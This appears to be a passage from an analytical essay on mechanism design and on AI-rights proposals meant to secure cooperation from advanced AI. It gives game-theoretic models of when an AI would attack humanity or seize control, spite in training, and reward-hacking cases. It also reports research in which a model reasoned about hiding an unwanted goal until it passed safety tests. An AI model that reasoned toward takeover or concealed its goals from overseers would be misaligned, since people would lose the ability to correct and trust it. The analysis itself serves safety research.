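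This mechanism is efficient only if B's dislike of A's success counts as much as B's wish to use the licence. Without that dislike, A would have won. A designer who maximizes total reported utility will sometimes satisfy motives they would rather discourage.

Ordinary auctions handle such preferences less well, even when the bidders know everything about each other. Jehiel and Moldovanu, in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, find that these auctions can be inefficient, have several equilibria and give bidders strategic reasons to stay away. Suppose a licence is worth 6 to A and 2 each to B and C, and both B and C would lose 5 if A won. In a second-price auction where A bids 6, B could outbid A and end up with 2 − 6 = −4, which is better than −5. C could do the same, but each would prefer the other to do it. In one equilibrium B blocks A, and in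 another C does. Either may stay away so that the other has to act, and if both stay away, A wins, although A's gain of 6 is less than their combined loss of 10.

The problem is harder when one player's private information affects how much another player values an outcome. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) show that if players' information has several dimensions, a mechanism can be both efficient and incentive-compatible only in special cases. One such case is private values, in which each player knows how much every outcome is worth to it, as firms A and B did. Efficiency and incentive compatibility are much easier to achieve together if each player's information is a single number.

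An oil field example from *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities* helps explain the result. The government can sell the field to a firm or extract the oil itself, and only the firm knows what is in the ground. Suppose the firm would make 5 from the field in either of two cases, but the government would make 2 in one and 8 in the other. Efficiency requires a sale only in the first case. The firm gains the same from buying in both cases, so it will give whichever report gets it the better deal. It is willing to tell the truth only if the price is exactly 5, which leaves it indifferent between buying and not buying. If the firm would instead make 6 in both cases, the price would have to be exactly 6. No single price can meet both requirements, and if the designer bases the price on the firm's reported profit, the firm has a reason to understate that profit.

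Preferences about other people often have this form. Someone may want to help a partner only if the partner deserves it or has good intentions, and the partner knows more about that than the helper does. Weibull's siblings are an extreme case. Each cares about what the other wants, so a designer who asks for their preferences does not get a private value from each to add up.

The designer also has to consider what the players believe about each other's preferences. *Robust Implementation* studies mechanisms that have to work for every type space, meaning every description of what players might want and believe. It shows by example that there may be no single mechanism that achieves the designer's aim in every type space, even if a different mechanism would work in each. A designer who cannot tell which type space applies may therefore have to narrow its aim.

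## Trade, rights and payment as ways to secure cooperation from advanced AI

Developers who cannot tell what an advanced AI system wants might still be able to make cooperation worthwhile for it. In the fullest proposal of this kind, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that governments should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies can. These rights are meant to protect people, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

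The proposal concerns systems that can carry out long-term plans, have goals that differ at least partly from their owners' goals, and are roughly as capable as people. Such a system might win or lose a fight with humanity. Salib and Goldstein set aside weaker systems, which people could switch off, and overwhelmingly powerful ones, which legal rights would not restrain.

### The game without rights

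Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner who finds that a system is pursuing a goal of its own has reason to retrain it, or to replace it with a more useful one. Either would stop the system from achieving its goal, so it has reason to resist, and the authorities would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein treat people and AI as two players who can each attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

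| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed of 2,000 and fear of 1,000. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects three assumptions: a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, attacking is safer than waiting for an attack, and fighting destroys a great deal, especially when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein concede that other games, such as a stag hunt, might describe the situation better, but they choose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

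Fines cannot deter an AI that owns nothing, because it cannot pay them. Harsher punishments add no deterrence, because the AI already expects people to shut it down if they can.

A government could instead forbid owners from deleting or retraining AI systems at will. People could still exploit an AI by making it work for them nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an exploited AI obeys because it gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by attacking. People exploit it because they get 3,500 that way and would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. The peace depends on this exploitation, because if people left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them.

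The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AI obedient, people would have to give it more than 1,000 of their 3,999, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. As with the earlier side payments, the arrangement can work only if greed exceeds fear, and here greed has fallen to 999 while fear is still 1,000. Even when greed does exceed fear, people must give something up for as long as the protection lasts, so an AI may doubt that they will maintain it.

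### Many small trades

Trade can benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a side that breaks the bargain, for example by taking the goods and refusing to pay, gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, so neither has reason to keep it. If a court makes whoever breaks the bargain compensate the victim, each might end up with 2, and both do better to keep the bargain.

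People and AI systems could not use a contract to rule out an attack, because a successful attacker would have no court to fear. They could make enforceable contracts about smaller things. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A single trade of this kind brings each side 3, which is tiny compared with 5,000, but trade can continue while an attack happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the game becomes:

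| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Their argument that rights would bring peace relies on five premises:

1. Without rights, each side does best to attack.
2. Courts will enforce small contracts between people and AI systems.
3. Trade will last long enough for its gains to exceed what an attack would bring.
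4. Each side expects the other to trade.
5. Each side prefers whichever course brings it more resources.

The last premise has strong support. More resources help an AI pursue almost any goal. It needs computing power, for example, whether it wants to find prime numbers or protect coral reefs. A designer can therefore offer it something useful without knowing its goal.

There is also evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these are average effects, and Ginges and colleagues found that some Israelis and Palestinians became angrier when a peace deal included money. Human enemies also have many needs in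 common, which an AI may not share.

### How much trade is enough

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades are necessary, but this is true only for a very patient player. Let γ be the present value of one unit received one trade later. Endless trade is then worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If γ is 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. The risk that trade will stop has the same effect. If each trade has more than a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last, the expected total is below 5,000 even for a player who does not discount future gains.

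Salib and Goldstein also set an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as though it would lose everything it had earned by trading. An AI that could keep its earnings would instead compare 5,000 with the value of the trades still to come. It would do better to attack a peaceful opponent at once if it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades, even if it had already made that many.

The proposal therefore depends on people continuing to have something to sell, which must be labour once an AI has bought the resources it wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay valuable even if AI systems became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the work herself would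 cost her $500 in lost fees.

An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that it can use all its computing power for something more valuable. But if it is short of electricity, which people also need, it may do the maintenance itself and seize the power stations. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that the AI gains more by trading than by taking everything people own. To argue that it does, Salib and Goldstein also rely on the costs and risks of fighting. They accept that these could become negligible for a sufficiently powerful AI, though they think it would have to be extremely powerful.

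Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side must trust the other, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Suppose an AI thinks that people will trade with probability p and otherwise attack, and that peaceful trade is worth V in total. Trading has the higher expected payoff if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, the AI must be more than 99.9 percent confident. The threshold falls to one half when V is 6,000 and to one sixth when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect risk dominance to favour cooperation, but it does so only if V exceeds 6,000, which requires more than 2,000 trades.

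Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, before AI systems can attack. People would show that they intended to cooperate by giving up some of the profit they could make from systems without rights. Similarly, bidders in one of the coordination experiments revealed their expectations by paying for a place in the game. However, very early rights might do AI systems little good. Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order, and they would wait until systems could reliably use the rights to their own benefit.

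### Deals, promises and fines

An owner might try to make a deal with a single system before any change in the law. What such a deal would have to offer depends on how much the AI could gain by seizing control. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward of r in every period until people shut it down, which happens with probability q per period. The AI can instead pay a one-time cost C to seize control, miss one period's reward, and then earn r forever. Its gain from doing so is

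γr/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − q)),

where γ is now the value of receiving one unit a period later. With r = 1, the formula gives these limits on C:

| γ | Chance of shutdown per period | Seizing control pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | Never pays |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 1% | Never pays |

A patient AI can therefore have a strong reason to seize control even if a shutdown is unlikely in any one period. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, because people would expect it to do so and try to shut it down first.

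Suppose we add to the model a payment, y, that the AI receives in each period it remains under human control. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent, γ is 0.99 and seizing control costs nothing, the AI does better by cooperating when y is above 0.97, a payment that nearly doubles its reward. Promising never to shut it down would also work, but people would lose their main protection against an AI that broke the deal.

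Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which may overstate the payment needed for a deal. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI in this example would need about a 51 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if it were offered no payment. People can therefore secure cooperation with a smaller payment if they can also make an attempt riskier.

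The AI must also believe the promise. The outside party in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme could secure cooperation at little cost because the players trusted it to pay. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI has little reason for such trust today, because it cannot enforce a contract and its owner can take whatever it earns, forbid the deal or delete the AI. If the AI in the example thinks there is a one in four chance that its owner will ever pay, the promise must rise from 0.97 to about 3.9 per period. A larger promise is also more tempting to break, so the AI may believe it less.

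Property rights would help with promises and also make fines possible. If an AI broke the rules, courts could take some of its savings or exclude it from profitable business. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AI systems from improving their own capabilities without oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. They would base each penalty on how much the violation could help an AI escape control, because the immediate harm might be zero. But a system that has just gained the right to own property may have few savings to take.

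An AI that trades peacefully for years could use the proceeds to become strong enough to win a war with few losses. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger and oppose giving AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or unrestricted copying. They still expect private law rights to reduce the overall risk, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. If the original game were a stag hunt instead, peace would be possible without rights, and letting AI systems accumulate wealth could endanger that peace.

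### Goals that trade does not serve

Resources are useful for almost any goal, so the gains from trade should matter to almost any AI. But those gains may not outweigh everything else the AI cares about, and an AI can also get resources by attacking.

Suppose an AI wants people out of power for its own sake and gives this a one-time value of 2,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent is then worth 7,000 to it. Each trade is worth 3, so 2,334 trades make peace worth more than attacking. If trade could continue forever and the AI did not discount the future, trade would eventually outweigh any fixed value. Now suppose the AI instead counts a loss of 4 for every round in which people remain in power. It then has a net loss of 1 per round, so more trade makes it worse off. An offer of more than 4 per round might succeed, but a promise of more rounds at 3 each would not.

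An AI whose goal requires few resources is harder to classify. Suppose it wants only to complete one long calculation, and either trade or a successful attack would give it enough computing power. It will choose whichever is more likely to let it finish. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that people will cancel its rights before it finishes and a 2 percent chance that an attack will fail, it will attack, and offering it more computing power will not change that. If people could make its position secure, the same AI would be easy to coexist with, because it would have no use for anything more. By contrast, Salib and Goldstein illustrate the benefits of trade with an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. That AI always has a use for more resources, because there are infinitely many primes.

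Some goals an AI might have, such as ruling people or controlling every computer in the world, require conflict. People could sell the AI computers and political favours, but no bargain that left people independent would fulfil the goal. An AI that cared even slightly about other things might still give up the goal for a large payment. But if the goal always came first, the AI would use whatever it earned to pursue it.

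A spiteful AI has a continuing reason to dislike trade, because people gain from each exchange as well. On the earlier model of spite, a trade that brings each side 3 is worth 3(1 − s) to it. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 5,000, since people then get nothing. The number of trades needed to make peace worth more is:

| s | Trades needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,667 |
| 0.5 | 3,334 |
| 0.9 | 16,667 |
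| 1 or more | No number is enough |

Giving a spiteful AI a larger share of the gains can persuade it to trade. An AI with an s of 2 would reject a trade worth 3 to each side, because it would value the trade at 3 − 2 × 3 = −3. If it received 5 and people received 1, it would value the trade at 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, but people would be accepting worse terms because of its spite. Damages controlled spiteful players in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a smaller sacrifice, but they require a court that survives the attack.

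### Conflict that costs the AI nothing

A war that is terrible for people can still make sense from the AI's point of view. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that everyone involved would prefer. Rational players might still fight such a war for three main reasons. They may be unsure how strong or determined the other side is, and have reason to hide this about themselves. They may be unable to commit to peace, as when one side expects the other to grow stronger and attacks while it can. Or they may fail to coordinate, for example because each commits to a demand that the other has committed to refuse.

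Contracts can help people and AI systems commit to agreements, at least in small matters. AI systems might have better ways to commit. Clifton suggests that they could let others inspect copies of them to see what they intend, or jointly build a successor that would carry out a treaty. But he warns that a greater ability to commit could make things worse, because it would make threats credible as well as promises.

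None of this prevents war when at least one side prefers fighting to every outcome the other would accept. Clifton gives two examples. A purely spiteful player cares only about making another player worse off. An unforgiving player would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it wants. He considers both unlikely, but sees them as the extremes of a range of "conflict-prone preferences" that make war more likely by reducing the number of acceptable settlements.

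We can see this in an example from Salib and Goldstein, in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 40 percent of the original total to each side on average, so they can agree on any division that gives both more than that. If the AI is spiteful and people are not, the smallest share it will accept is (0.4 + 0.6s)/(1 + s):

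| s | AI's smallest acceptable share | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 46.7% | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 4 | 56% | 4 |

Some room for agreement remains for any finite s, because people will give up as much as 60 percent to avoid the war. Agreement becomes less likely as the room shrinks, since a small mistake about the other side's strength may prevent it. If both sides had an s of 1, there would be no room. Any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and each would prefer a settlement to fighting only if it got more than half.

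An AI's unforgiving nature can be enough to rule out a deal. If it would rather fight forever than accept less than 70 percent, people would have to take less than they expect from war to satisfy it. A preference for risk can also make a deal harder to reach, because a player who enjoys gambling will demand more than 40 percent to give up an even chance of winning 80 percent.

### How training might produce spite

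Developers might avoid some of these difficulties by not creating spiteful systems. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group as well as a general wish to do harm.

Training could favour spite if it rewards systems for beating each other. Suppose a system can score 5 while its rival scores 6, or sacrifice 2 points to reduce the rival's score by 4. If developers keep whichever system scores higher, the sacrifice helps the system, because it wins 3 to 2 instead of losing 6 to 5. If they reward each system for its own score, it does better to keep the 5 points. A system that repeatedly wins by hurting others may come to value hurting them for its own sake.

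Macé and colleagues describe three other ways in which training could produce spite. A spiteful system may get its way because others expect it to fight even when fighting harms it, as in the table above, where the AI with an s of 1 can hold out for half. A system might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain. Finally, it might apply a useful lesson too broadly. For example, systems that threaten to punish any defection forever may cooperate so reliably in training that they never carry out the threat. Training then does nothing to moderate it, and they may punish far too harshly when somebody eventually defects.

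Developers could take some fairly easy precautions against these possibilities. They could reward absolute rather than relative performance, replace some zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, filter out examples of pointless retaliation, and test for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour. The tests would have to distinguish spite from justified punishment, since a system that never punishes anyone may be unable to deter exploitation.

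Removing spite could also put an AI at a disadvantage. In the war example, an AI with no spite would accept 40 percent, so a rival who knew this could offer it less than it would offer a spiteful AI. An AI that shared human values might therefore get worse deals from a hostile competitor. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because the competitor may not know how spiteful the AI is.

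Macé and colleagues are less confident that developers can reduce spite in a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. If motives that form early in training shape the system's final goal, developers must predict both those motives and how they will develop. If the early stages matter little, choosing a less competitive training objective might help, but not if the system only pretends to pursue it. They propose these precautions on theoretical grounds and report no experiment showing that any of them works.

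### Incentives and training

Changing incentives and shaping preferences in training are different ways to secure cooperation, and they require different knowledge:

| | Changing incentives | Shaping preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or lawmakers need to know | How the AI weighs resources against its other aims, and whether it trusts them | Which goals a given kind of training will produce |
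| They need to control | Payments, courts and the cost of attacking, for as long as an attack is possible | The training of every dangerous system |
| Typical failure | The AI wants something else, or becomes too strong to need trade | The AI learns the wrong goal and nobody notices |

Defenders of incentives can reply that shaping preferences is not a real alternative, because nobody knows how to do it reliably. Salib and Goldstein give examples of systems that learned the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one system for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Another learned to collect apples, along with shields that protected it from monsters, and it kept collecting shields when researchers moved it to a world without monsters. Its reward was apparently right, unlike the boat-racing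 system's, but researchers could not tell from that reward during training whether the system sought shields for protection or for their own sake.

Checking a finished system is difficult too. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have an unwanted goal, and it reasoned that it should hide the goal until it had passed its safety tests. A developer that managed to instil the right goals would make only its own systems safe. Salib and Goldstein doubt that governments could prevent everyone else from building dangerous ones, given the political obstacles and international competition. Even if every system faithfully served its developer, systems that served rival groups could come into conflict.

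If developers cannot find out what an AI wants, they have a good reason not to rely on training alone, but also a reason not to rely on incentives, because they cannot be sure that the AI wants the gains from trade more than whatever it could get by attacking. Years of honest trading would not prove that it does, because a patient AI with hostile aims would also trade honestly until it was strong enough to win. Contract rights are limited too, because a government can protect AI systems only from owners in its own territory.

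Training and incentives each have to achieve less when they are combined. In the trading example, reducing s from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the number of trades needed from 16,667 to 3,334, so training can help without removing spite completely. Incentives in turn give people some protection if training fails. Macé and colleagues recommend working on spite because an AI with the wrong goals may still be less likely to start a destructive conflict if it has no wish to hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein discuss a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to obey the law, and would also make the systems liable to lose money or freedoms if they break it.

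Saklakov models an aligned AI, one that shares human values, as losing so much by seizing control that no possible gain could justify it. Some people could not be paid to do certain things because they had the same kind of preference; here, the AI refuses to attack. An AI that would not harm people whatever it was offered would need no payment to remain peaceful, and nobody else could bribe it to attack. Developers would still have to find out whether they had built such a system or one that would attack if someone offered it more than anyone had so far.
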